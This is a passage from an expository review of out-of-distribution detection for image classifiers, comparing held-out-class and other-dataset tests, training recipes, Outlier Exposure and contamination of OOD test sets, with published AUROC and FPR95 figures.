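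Roady and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but weak features could produce it. ResNet-18 has 512 final features. Suppose that, after the scaling in the Mahalanobis formula, known images vary around their class mean with a variance of 1 in each direction. Their average squared distance from that mean is 512. Now suppose the OOD images activate the features weakly, so their standard deviation is only 0.8, around a point at a squared distance of 100 from the nearest class mean. Their average squared distance from that mean is

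100 + 0.64 × 512 ≈ 428

The OOD images are centred in the wrong place but still get smaller distances than the known ones, much as flat patches of wall did under the pixel model. Background training fits this account, because it trains the network to give background images features near zero, and it made Mahalanobis distance perform worse on the dataset that supplied those images.

Changing the training can also remove the gap for other detectors. In a third version of the experiment, Roady and colleagues replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. On Places, all six detectors then did slightly better on held-out scenes than on ImageNet objects, though by less than one point for five of them. Across all 36 combinations of detector, training method and dataset, held-out classes gave the lower AUROC in 25.

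Cottier's Tiny ImageNet classifiers are the other clear exception, with an MSP average of 67.4% between datasets and 72.6% within. The average between datasets is made up of very different results:

| OOD images for Tiny ImageNet classifiers | AUROC of MSP |
|---|---|
| SVHN | 81.8% |
| LSUN | 75.6% |
| Other ImageNet-1k classes | 74.6% |
| Textures | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-O | 69.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 50.7% |
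| Noise with only two pixel values | 49.4% |

The classifiers couldn't tell noise from photographs of known objects. (In his discussion, Cottier gives 45.0% and 42.9% for the two kinds of noise, but his detailed results list those figures under another detector.) Without the two noise sets, the between-dataset average is 74.3%, and the held-out classes are again the harder test, by 1.7 points. Removing noise from the other comparisons gives gaps of 6.2 points for CIFAR-10 and 3.9 for CIFAR-100. The gap is probably smallest for Tiny ImageNet partly because its OOD sets include ImageNet-O, whose makers selected images that fool classifiers, and other ImageNet classes prepared in the same way as the known ones.

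The two measures also give opposite results on Tiny ImageNet. With noise included, held-out classes are easier to detect by AUROC but slightly harder by Cottier's FPR95 (66.6% against 64.5%).

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) tested specialised classifiers, each trained on a single kind of image, such as medical, agricultural or satellite pictures. They report an FPR95 of 53% when models trained on medical images had to detect handwritten MNIST digits, a task that would be trivial for a person.

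Their explanation resembles the one that Long and colleagues give for new styles. Every image in an X-ray dataset is an X-ray, so recognising it as one does nothing to separate one disease from another. They prove that a network which keeps only the minimum needed to predict the class ends up with

I(x_d; z) = 0

where x_d stands for the features that identify the kind of image, z for the network's internal representation, and I for mutual information, which is zero when one quantity tells nothing about the other. The proof assumes that x_d is independent of the features that identify the class. Real networks don't compress their inputs that thoroughly, so the theorem describes a tendency more than an outcome.

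In measurements by Yang, Kar and colleagues, the gap depended heavily on the features. A ResNet-50 trained first on ImageNet and then on the specialised images had an FPR95 of 38.9% on other kinds of image and 61.8% on new classes of the same kind, a gap of 23 points. They also measured nearest-neighbour distance in the features of a general-purpose network that they did not train further. This method's FPR95 was lower on other kinds of image, at 0.9%, but higher on new classes of the same kind, at 79.7%, a gap of 79 points.

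Within-dataset tests are therefore harder on average across the detectors and datasets that people have tried, but a detector that copes with held-out classes can still fail on inputs further from the training data. A developer who ran only the within-dataset test on Tiny ImageNet would see an AUROC of 72.6% and wouldn't know that the classifier was at chance on noise.

### Unknown objects inside the ImageNet validation set

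All the within-dataset tests so far need a classifier trained on fewer classes than usual. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, found a way to test a standard 1,000-class classifier on unknown objects from its own dataset. They looked for labeling mistakes in the ImageNet-1k validation set, the 50,000 images researchers normally use to measure accuracy. Some of these images are labeled as one of the 1,000 classes but show something that belongs to none of them.

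They could do this because Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had just relabelled the entire validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). Seven trained annotators worked through related groups of classes with suggestions from several models. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong and found that 3.8% of the images contained no object from any ImageNet-1k class.

Rozumnyi and colleagues started from 2,597 images that the relabelling had not assigned to any class. The annotators had marked 474 of them as containing no ImageNet-1k class and 2,123 as uncertain. For each image, new annotators saw five kinds of evidence:

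- a description by GPT-5.4, which could name an ImageNet-1k class or anything else;
- the results of a reverse image search;
- the original label;
- the known classes that a model ranked as most similar to the image;
- the known classes that the earlier annotators had often confused with the original label.

Two annotators judged every image independently. They could call it OOD only if they could name the object and saw no ImageNet-1k object anywhere in the picture. If they agreed, the verdict was final. If not, a third annotator joined them, and the image counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed.

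This left 655 OOD images from 522 classes. Another 962 images contained a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous and were excluded from the experiments. Even among the 474 images that the first annotators had marked as containing no known class, 197 did contain one. The strict procedure makes the 655 images more trustworthy, but it also excludes many of the most doubtful images, so 655 is not an estimate of how many unknown objects the validation set contains.

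More than half of the images show something closely related to the original label, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel or a concert tuba labelled as a French horn. Others are stranger, such as a cloudy sky labelled as wool.

The main results use EVA02-L, the classifier with the highest accuracy on the corrected labels among those in the study, at 91.5%. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 post-hoc detectors and report the best one for each OOD set, so no set suffers from an unlucky choice of detector. FPR95 here has its more common meaning, the share of OOD images accepted. The table adds ResNet-50, an older network trained only on ImageNet-1k:

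| OOD images | Number | ResNet-50, FPR95 | EVA02-L, FPR95 | EVA02-L, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 31.4% | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 44.9% | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 59.4% | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 64.1% | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 33.7% | 21.2% | 94.1% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Hard | 49,000 | 73.1% | 33.1% | 92.7% |
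| IN1k-OOD, an older collection | 50,000 | 63.7% | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 80.2% | 65.0% | 84.2% |

With EVA02-L, a detector that accepts about one in 80 plant photographs also accepts nearly two thirds of the unknown objects from ImageNet's own validation set. This is only slightly better than plain MSP, which accepts 70.5% of them. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 30 classifiers, and the acceptance rate for these objects never fell below 64.4%.

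Fi-ImageNet-1k is also the hardest set for ResNet-50, but only by 7 points. Moving from ResNet-50 to EVA02-L lowers FPR95 by 40 points or more on three of the other sets and by 15 on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The gap is wide for EVA02-L mainly because it improves so much on the other sets. Part of that improvement may come from its earlier training on ImageNet-21k, which contains many of the classes in those sets.

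EVA02-L's AUROC is slightly lower on IN1k-OOD than on Fi-ImageNet-1k, but its FPR95 is 17 points better on IN1k-OOD. Several of the full-size sets contain some known objects, which makes the scores on those sets look worse than they should.

The small number of images is not a serious problem. If a detector accepts a share p of n independent OOD images, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.65 × 0.35 / 655) ≈ 1.9 percentage points

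As a check, Rozumnyi and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of 655 images from each of the other sets. The average FPR95 over the draws was always within 0.13 points of the full result.

How the images were chosen matters more. When ImageNet was made, human checkers mistakenly approved each one as an example of a known class because they thought it looked like that class. Cottier's held-out classes were a random half of the list, and many of them resembled nothing in the other half. The 65% therefore reflects both the source that the OOD images share with the known ones and the unusually large number of lookalikes among them. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

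### Could errors in the training labels explain the result?

The classifiers may have learned to accept these images from similar mistakes in their training data. If the training set contains tayras labelled as weasels, a classifier that confidently calls a tayra a weasel is reproducing those labels. The 65% would then measure bad labels more than a failure to notice new objects.

The premise is plausible because the makers of ImageNet used the same procedure for the training and validation images, as *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out. If unknown objects were as common in the training set as the 655 confirmed cases are in the validation set, its 1.28 million images would contain nearly 17,000 of them, or about 17 per class.

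Nobody knows how many training images contain no known class, because the relabelling covers only the validation set. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes an automatic check of the training set in which about 90% of the labels agreed with a model's predictions. The other 10% doesn't give that number, because it includes mistakes by the model and pictures with several objects.

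Wrong training labels can also hurt OOD detection. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) tests 20 post-hoc detectors on classifiers trained with such labels and reports that even a low rate of label errors causes difficulty for many detectors. But the paper studies mislabelled images of known classes, which is not quite the same problem as unknown objects labelled as a known class.

A better check is to look at models that never trained on ImageNet's labels. Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, and they classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight of them without any training on ImageNet. Using only the names of the known classes, their best FPR95 values on Fi-ImageNet-1k ranged from 71.8% to 87.0%, no better than most of the classifiers. (Adding the names of plausible unknown classes brought the best model down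 to about 51%.)

These models are weaker detectors on other OOD sets too, so the high rates alone don't settle the matter. The difference between two OOD sets is more informative, because a generally weak model should do badly on both:

| Model | Trained on ImageNet-1k labels? | NINCO, FPR95 | Fi-ImageNet-1k, FPR95 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 59.4% | 80.2% | 20.8 points |
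| Eight vision-language models, average | No | 60.9% | 79.7% | 18.8 points |
| EVA02-L | Yes | 16.9% | 65.0% | 48.1 points |

Performance drops from NINCO to Fi-ImageNet-1k by almost the same amount for the vision-language models as for ResNet-50. If errors in the training labels were the main cause, the drop should be clearly larger for ResNet-50. The comparison is rough, because the vision-language figures use a single detection score, based on the highest class probability, while the other figures use the best of 21 scores. The vision-language models' training text may also contain some of the same errors, since people who write captions also confuse tayras with weasels.

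A second piece of evidence comes from DINOv3, a large network that learned its features without labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues left those features unchanged and trained only a final layer on ImageNet-1k. With the best detector, it still accepted 64.4% of the images, almost the same share as EVA02-L. Wrong labels can't have shaped the features, though they could have affected the final layer and the class averages that this detector uses.

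Errors in the training labels may add to the failure, but they are unlikely to be the main reason. Both explanations remain possible for EVA02-L's much larger difference, because the model trained on ImageNet labels and also had other training that probably helped it on NINCO. A direct test would be to correct the training labels, retrain the same classifier and check whether the 65% falls.

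## How the choice of test changes which method looks best

The choice of test affects which detector looks best because some detectors lose more points than others on held-out classes. With Roady and colleagues' Places classifier, OpenMax scored 10 points higher than Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet objects but 9 points lower on held-out scenes.

### A better classifier instead of a better detector

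Researchers in open-set recognition long compared their methods with MSP from a fairly weak classifier. Vaze and colleagues checked how much of the methods' lead came from the classifier's weakness. They trained an ordinary classifier and two versions of a leading method, ARPL, on the standard small open-set tests. ARPL learns a "reciprocal point" for each class, which represents everything outside that class, and scores an image by its distance from these points. The second version, ARPL + CS, also trains on artificial "confusing samples".

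Across methods and datasets, accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC on the unknown ones. A new method that raises accuracy will therefore tend to raise AUROC too, even if it does nothing specifically to detect unknown classes.

Vaze and colleagues then trained the ordinary classifier for longer, with stronger image augmentation and with label smoothing, which lowers the target probability of the correct class slightly below 100%. They also replaced MSP with the maximum logit. The table gives AUROC on four of the six standard tests:

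| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+50 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, as earlier papers reported it | 88.6% | 67.7% | 80.5% | 57.7% |
| MSP, better training | 96.0% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 82.7% |
| Maximum logit, better training | 97.1% | 93.6% | 96.5% | 83.0% |
| ARPL + CS, as published | 96.7% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 78.2% |
| ARPL + CS, better training | 96.8% | 93.9% | 96.7% | 82.5% |

Better training raised MSP's average score across all six tests by 13.9 points, and switching to the maximum logit added another 1.7. With the same training, ARPL + CS and the plain classifier differ by only 0.03 points on average. OpenHybrid has a higher published score on CIFAR-10 (95.0%), but Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce its results with a training run a tenth as long.

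Their explanation is that more accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, and therefore better at detecting new classes. A well-calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time when its top probability is 70%, so low confidence is a reliable sign that it may be wrong. The step from calibration to detecting new classes is weak, because calibration concerns images of known classes. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on trucks and still be sure that an automobile, a class held out of training, is a truck.

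On their own Semantic Shift Benchmark, Vaze and colleagues compared the maximum logit with ARPL again, using a ResNet-50:

| Known classes | ARPL, Easy / Hard | Maximum logit, Easy / Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 83.5% / 75.5% | 88.3% / 79.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.0% / 77.7% | 90.7% / 82.3% |
| ImageNet-1k | 79.3% / 74.0% | 78.7% / 72.8% |

The paper calls the difference between the two methods negligible. That is fair for ImageNet, but on birds and aircraft the simpler method is ahead by about 4 to 5 points. Moving from Easy to Hard classes lowers both methods' scores by more than the gap between them.

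### Training on extra outliers

Outlier Exposure works much like Roady and colleagues' background training: it pushes the classifier towards equal class probabilities on a large set of extra images. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, compared it with ordinary training and ARPL + CS on both kinds of test. The extra images were 300,000 random photographs. These are AUROC figures for a small network, ResNet-18, with the maximum logit as the score:

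| Training | CIFAR-10 against six other datasets | Held-out CIFAR-10 classes | Held-out Tiny ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 92.54% | 81.31% |
| ARPL + CS | 95.05% | 93.16% | 84.79% |
| Outlier Exposure | 98.58% | 96.28% | 80.19% |

Outlier Exposure ranks first by a wide margin in the first two columns and last in the third. The choice of detection score can make this reversal much larger. GradNorm compares the classifier's predicted probabilities with equal class probabilities and bases its score on the size of the resulting gradients. Combined with Outlier Exposure, it had the best average of any score on the six other datasets (99.38%) and the worst on the held-out Tiny ImageNet classes (60.56%).

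Wang and colleagues then moved to the Semantic Shift Benchmark and a ResNet-50. They took the extra images either from Places or from YFCC15M, a much larger and more general collection:

| Training | ImageNet, Easy / Hard | Birds, Easy / Hard | Aircraft, Easy / Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.28% / 75.05% | 88.29% / 79.33% | 90.65% / 82.55% |
| Outlier Exposure, Places | 82.42% / 75.58% | 79.16% / 73.83% | 88.38% / 79.19% |
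| Outlier Exposure, YFCC15M | 79.37% / 72.55% | 75.19% / 70.28% | 74.20% / 66.63% |

With Places images, Outlier Exposure helped a little on ImageNet but lowered the score by 9 points on the Easy bird classes. With YFCC15M, it lowered the score by 16 points on the Easy aircraft classes.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of OOD test images among the known and the extra training images. The neighbours came from the extra images on the small benchmarks, but often did not on the large ones. Detection also got worse as the distance between the extra images and the OOD set grew. When they used YFCC15M to train the small CIFAR-10 classifiers, it did not match the 300,000 random images either.

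The method therefore seems to work mainly when the extra images resemble the OOD images in the test. The background images used by Roady and colleagues were an extreme case because they came from the same dataset as the OOD images. A bird from a held-out species looks like other birds, and random web photographs contain little that would help a classifier tell it from a known species.

This comparison changes both the size of the problem and the kind of test, so it can't show that scale alone explains the result. The small benchmarks suggest that scale isn't the only cause, because Outlier Exposure already fell behind on Tiny ImageNet with only 20 known classes.

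### Tuning on one kind of OOD image

Many detectors have settings that researchers usually choose by trying several values on a sample of OOD images. This gives the detector some of the same information as Outlier Exposure, though much less. ReAct, for example, caps unusually large activations before computing a score, and Wang and colleagues found that the best cap differed between OOD datasets.

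The invented detector with an object cue and a style cue shows what can go wrong. Suppose its only setting is the weight of the style cue relative to the object cue. As before, known and OOD images differ by 1 standard deviation in the object cue. Between datasets they also differ by 3 in the style cue, and within a dataset by nothing. The AUROC for three settings is:

| Weight of the style cue | Other dataset | Held-out classes |
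|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.7% | 58.8% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 76.0% |

Tuning on another dataset leads to a weight of 3, while tuning on held-out classes leads to 0. Each choice gives the best of the three results on the test that matches the tuning and the worst on the other test. Compared with a weight of 3, the middle setting scores only one point lower between datasets and ten points higher on held-out classes. Neither kind of tuning would find it, but tuning on a validation sample with both kinds of OOD image might.

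Tuning on held-out classes also means training a second classifier without them and hoping that the chosen setting suits the full one.

For classifiers trained on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, OpenOOD v1.5 also draws the tuning images and one of the far-OOD tests from the same source, OpenImage-O. A detector with many settings can therefore adapt to web photographs of things plainly unlike the known classes, while the near-OOD tests use classes much closer to the known ones.

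### What newer scores respond to

Even without tuning, a post-hoc detector can do better on one test than on another. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compares nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k, using two sets of images of new objects, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD. The ImageNet-OOD images come from 637 hand-picked ImageNet-21k classes and look much like the training photographs.

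Two of the scores in the table are new here. ViM combines the features with the logits, and ASH-B removes a large share of the activations and computes the energy from the rest. The figures are AUROC, averaged over the 13 networks:

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% |
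| Nearest-neighbour distance | 76.0% | 59.3% |

ASH-B is 5.5 points better than MSP, the 2016 baseline, on OpenImage-O but 0.3 points worse on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine scores beats MSP by as much as one point.

The paper attributes the lost gains to newer scores reacting more to covariate shift, which is a change in how images look. The table alone doesn't establish this, because the objects in OpenImage-O may also be less like the known ones. A second experiment controls for overall similarity. It uses ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of known ImageNet classes. The researchers divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet-1k image. They measured distance with a network trained without labels on a different dataset.

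At equal distances, energy, ViM and ReAct all detected artistic versions of known objects better than photographs of new ones. The same pattern appears when the two sets are tested directly against each other. With the new objects as the OOD images and ImageNet-R as the known images, MSP orders 48.0% of pairs correctly, the maximum logit 40.4%, and ReAct 35.0%. With sketches as the known images, nearest-neighbour distance orders only 26.3% correctly. In most pairs, these detectors would therefore reject the artistic version of a known object before the photograph of a new one.

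ViM rated one image of an ostrich as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Zooming in on the bird was enough to lower that figure to 61.6%, although the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence.

The paper also tests detectors on networks with random weights, which have not learned any classes and so have no basis for calling an image unfamiliar. The detectors still gave blurred photographs high OOD scores and gave noisy ones lower scores than ordinary ones. Detection on ImageNet-OOD stayed close to chance. Part of the reaction to blur and noise evidently comes from how the network and the score are computed, not from training.

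These results also change the meaning of another finding by Wang and colleagues. They recommend the maximum logit and energy because both depend on the magnitude of the feature vector, which tends to be larger for known images, and because both did consistently well on small and large benchmarks. With an ordinary ResNet-50, however, the advantage over MSP is almost entirely on covariate shift:

| Test | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
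|---|---|---|---|
| New classes, average of four tests | 80.68% | 80.74% | 80.65% |
| Artistic versions of known classes (ImageNet-R) | 80.53% | 86.71% | 87.04% |

Here Wang and colleagues count the artistic versions as images to detect, so 87.04% is a success. If OOD means new classes, the same figure means that the detector often rejects images it should accept.

### Known images that the classifier gets wrong

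Even when the OOD images stay the same, two detectors can differ in how they treat the known ones. Let *a* be the classifier's accuracy. The AUROC is then a weighted average of two parts:

AUROC = a · AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) · AUROC(wrong)

The first part compares OOD images with the known images that the classifier labels correctly, and the second compares them with the known images it gets wrong. A detector can improve its total by doing better on either part.

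*ImageNet-OOD* applies this kind of breakdown to the maximum logit and MSP, whose totals differ by 0.7 points on the new classes. The paper ranks all the test images by each score and looks at three groups separately:

- The new objects have nearly identical ranks under both scores.
- Correctly classified known images rank slightly higher under MSP.
- Misclassified known images rank higher under the maximum logit.

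So the maximum logit does better because it accepts more known images that the classifier gets wrong, and it is no better at detecting the new objects. The classifier often misclassifies images with a low MSP but a high maximum logit, like the earlier one of two similar dog breeds.

The gain is legitimate if the goal is to detect new classes, because a misclassified dog still belongs to a known class. It is a drawback for someone who wants the detector to catch every wrong answer. When the paper counts misclassified known images as images to reject, MSP scores higher, at 86.9% to 84.1%. The breakdown covers only these two scores, so it doesn't show whether other newer detectors gain in the same way.

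Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured both parts for a wider range of scores. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers. Three of the detectors show how differently they can treat mistakes. GRAM is a score based on statistics of the features in many layers, from shallow to deep:

| Score | Correct known images against OOD | Wrong known images against OOD | Correct against wrong known images |
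|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

MSP is the best of the three methods at separating OOD images from known images that the classifier gets right, but it falls to last when the known images that the classifier gets wrong are included. At an accuracy of 76%, typical of these classifiers, roughly one in four known images is misclassified, and the formula gives totals of about 85.2% for MSP, 87.9% for nearest-neighbour distance and 89.7% for GRAM.

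In the last column, however, GRAM's scores don't separate the classifier's correct predictions from its incorrect ones, whereas MSP's scores do so fairly well. A benchmark that reports only the total doesn't show this difference.

### One network, 56 ways to train it

Researchers usually compare post-hoc detectors on a single classifier with standard training, so the one that does best may simply suit that classifier. Krumpl and colleagues therefore kept the network (ResNet-50) and the training data (ImageNet-1k) fixed and varied only the training recipe. The 56 recipes include different kinds of augmentation, training without labels, longer schedules, and adversarial training, which trains a network to withstand small malicious changes to an image.

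The eight OOD sets fall into four categories. The near and far sets are those of OpenOOD v1.5. The "extreme" sets contain handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and the "synthetic" sets contain artificial images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor.

Their results complicate the advice to train a better classifier. Up to the 76.2% accuracy of the standard recipe, more accurate classifiers detected OOD images better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. Across all the recipes, it was 0.04, practically zero. The same rise and fall appeared in all four categories of OOD images.

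A correlation of −0.08 is too weak to say that higher accuracy generally harms detection, but some training recipes do harm it a lot. AugMix, an augmentation method, reached 77.6% accuracy and an average AUROC of 89.7%. TorchVision 2, a modern recipe with heavy regularisation, had the highest accuracy, 80.9%, but an average AUROC of 74.3%. Krumpl and colleagues find that such recipes compress the features and narrow the range of the maximum logit, so its values for known and OOD images overlap more.

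The contrast with Vaze and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because accuracy can improve in different ways. On ImageNet, they compared different architectures and found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 with AUROC on the Hard classes and 0.63 on the Easy ones. Within the ResNet family, the correlation was almost perfect. But those networks differed mainly in depth, and a deeper network may gain accuracy by learning richer features. A recipe that blends pairs of training images, as MixUp does, can gain accuracy while making the classifier's outputs less useful to a detector.

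The training recipe also changes which detector performs best. SCALE, which rescales the features before computing the energy, had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, but its results varied a lot. ReAct, ASH and SCALE all did best, or nearly so, with the standard recipe, and Krumpl and colleagues suspect that these methods were fitted to it. GRAM came second with an average rank of 6.54 and lost only 1.7 points on average when the recipe changed. GRAM dates from 2020, so here too, recent methods compare less well with older ones than they would in a test on one standard classifier.

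### Changing what the network learns to optimise

The loss function can affect near-OOD and far-OOD results differently. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, trained the same small network, ResNet-18, with four losses under the OpenOOD v1.5 rules:

- Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss.
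- Triplet loss moves each image closer to one of its own class than to one of another class.
- Prototype loss gathers each class around a central point.
- Average precision loss trains the network to rank images of a class above all others.

The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC, averaged over five runs:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
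| Cross-entropy | 88.23% / 90.98% | 80.94% / 80.46% | 83.54% / 91.16% |
| Triplet | 88.85% / 92.25% | 76.95% / 80.50% | 74.44% / 84.70% |
| Prototype | 87.87% / 91.28% | 79.95% / 79.85% | 80.78% / 89.73% |
| Average precision | 88.80% / 92.34% | 79.32% / 77.68% | 82.47% / 90.54% |

On CIFAR-100, triplet loss ranks last at detecting near-OOD images and first at detecting far-OOD ones. Its 0.04-point lead on far-OOD images is meaningless, because results varied by about a point between runs, but its 4-point deficit on near-OOD images is far larger than the variation there. Far-OOD results alone would make triplet loss look as good as cross-entropy, even though its classifier labels only 69% of known images correctly, compared with 77% for cross-entropy.

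On ImageNet-200, however, the four losses rank in the same order on near-OOD and far-OOD images. Near-OOD images also aren't always harder. On CIFAR-100, the other three losses all did slightly better on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones.

The near-OOD images for the CIFAR classifiers come from other, similar datasets, so these figures don't directly measure detection of held-out classes. Genç and colleagues also paired each loss with the detection score that suits it, such as nearest-neighbour distance for triplet loss. The table therefore compares combinations of a loss and a score, and some of the difference may come from the score.

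### The test or the method

Krumpl and colleagues estimated how much each choice matters by dividing up the variation in AUROC across their classifiers, detectors and categories of OOD image. The category explained the most variation, at 34.2%. The pairing of classifier and detector was second, at 21.1%, far ahead of the choice of classifier or detector alone. The combination of all three explained another 8.7%.

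The kind of OOD image is therefore a better predictor of a paper's score than the detector, which predicts little on its own. But these percentages depend on what the study included. Its four categories range from close relatives of ImageNet classes to handwritten digits, so they were bound to produce large differences. In a study with only near-OOD sets, the category would account for a smaller share.

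When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD images, the pairing's share rose to 33.4%. All the detectors perform poorly on near-OOD images in much the same way, so a good pairing makes less difference there. The easier test sets can therefore decide a ranking averaged over many sets, because the detectors differ most on them. A detector can lead such a ranking without being noticeably better than MSP at recognising a new class that resembles the known ones.

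## Mislabelled images and classes the model has already seen

Some of the poor performance on near-OOD images comes from mislabelled images. If a picture in the OOD group shows a known class, a detector that accepts it is right but is marked wrong. This contamination makes a test look harder than it is. Pretraining can make a test look easier than it is. Many current classifiers start from a network trained on a much larger collection, which may include the classes that the test treats as new.

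### Known objects among the OOD images

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) describes two ways known classes can get into an OOD set for ImageNet-1k classifiers. Sometimes a whole class overlaps a known one, as "hayfield" in Places overlaps the ImageNet-1k class "hay". In other cases the class is new, but some of its photographs also show an object from a known class. Pictures of table knives may include a plate, and the "striped" pictures in Textures often show zebras.

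To find out how common this is, they took about 400 random images from each of the usual OOD sets and looked for any object from the 1,000 known classes, even in the background. They ignored unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample. These are the shares for ten of the sets:

| OOD set | Source | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Places, 50 scene categories | Another dataset | 59.5% |
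| Species, wildlife and fungi | Another dataset | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Easy | ImageNet-21k | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Hard | ImageNet-21k | 41.6% |
| Galil and colleagues' test | ImageNet-21k | 38.2% |
| IN1k-OOD | ImageNet-21k | 32.1% |
| Textures | Another dataset | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21k | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Another dataset | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | Another dataset | 2.5% |

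With samples of this size, each share could be off by up to about 5 points. The two most contaminated sets come from other datasets, so contamination also affects tests that don't use related ImageNet classes.

Filtering by class name can miss many images of known classes. Galil and colleagues had removed several kinds of doubtful class, but more than a third of their remaining images still showed a known class. For example, they had kept the class "orange tree", although "orange" is an ImageNet-1k class.

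The same thing can happen when researchers retrain a classifier without some of its classes. In Roady and colleagues' test on half of ImageNet, a photograph labelled with a held-out object could also show a known one. This is probably less of a problem for CIFAR-10, whose small photographs mostly show one object.

### What contamination does to a score

Let c be the share of "OOD" images that show a known class, r the share of those that the detector accepts, and f the share of truly unknown images that it accepts. The measured false positive rate is then

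FPR = c · r + (1 − c) · f

If 20% of the images in an out-of-distribution test set show known classes, and the detector correctly accepts 95% of those, its measured FPR95 is at least 0.20 × 0.95 = 19%, even if it rejects every truly unknown image. A detector that accepts 30% of the truly unknown images has a measured FPR95 of 43%.

Contamination lowers AUROC in a similar way. If the contaminated images score like ordinary images from known classes, only half of the pairs containing them count as correctly ordered, so 20% contamination limits a perfect detector to an AUROC of 90%.

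Contamination can also hide differences between detectors, because the formula multiplies the part of the score that depends on unknown images by 1 − c, which is only about 0.4 for Places. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Places sample, the FPR95 of a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) fell by 19.6 points with MSP and by 26.3 with Mahalanobis distance. On Species, it fell by 25.6 and 33.2 points, respectively. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the supposed errors on Species were images containing a known object.

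Removing these images can also reverse a ranking. With EfficientNet-B7, a convolutional network, they compared MSP with a score based on the cosine similarity between an image's features and the average features of each class:

| Score | FPR95, all Places images in the sample | FPR95, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 66.7% | 59.5% |
| Cosine similarity | 70.4% | 51.6% |

Cosine similarity looked worse than MSP before the test set was cleaned because it accepted more of the images that did not belong there. Judging from the figures, it accepted about 82% of the images later removed, while MSP accepted about 71%. Only about 150 images remained after cleaning, so its new lead of 8 points is a difference of about a dozen images.

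A better classifier can lose credit in the same way. One OOD image shows a flying fox with oranges in the background. The vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the detector accepted the image, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the image as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the detector rejected it, which counted as correct.

But the 19% floor depends on detectors treating contaminated images like ordinary known ones, and they often don't. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' experiments, EVA02-L with its best detector accepted only 25.3% of the full Places set. If nearly 60% of those images show a known class, the detector must have rejected more than half of the known-class images. The researchers had also picked the detector with the lowest score on that set, which favours detectors that reject known objects.

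The shares in the table depend on what counts as showing a known class. Under the strict rule, an image of a road with a pole beside it is contaminated because "pole" is an ImageNet-1k class. Someone who wants the classifier to name the main subject of a photograph might want that image rejected. The shares would be smaller under a rule that ignored background objects.

### Cleaning a test by hand

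Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that no automatic filter could produce a test that was both clean and difficult, because the filter would have to solve the same problem as the test. For NINCO they therefore inspected every image themselves. They began with classes that were new by definition, and checked dictionary entries, species lists and Wikipedia in doubtful cases. They excluded any class that fit one of the names given to a known class. The Sumatran orangutan, for example, was excluded because the known class includes the general name "orangutan" as well as the scientific name of the Bornean species.

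Then they went through the photographs of each class. Beside each photograph they displayed the five known classes that a vision transformer ranked most likely, because 1,000 classes are hard to keep in mind. They removed any image that showed even part of a known object, and any image they were unsure about. They also removed photographs that did not show the unknown object, such as pictures of animal tracks. The resulting dataset has 64 classes, 35 of them from the badly contaminated Species set.

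*ImageNet-OOD* relies more on removing whole classes. It starts from a processed version of ImageNet-21k and proceeds as follows:

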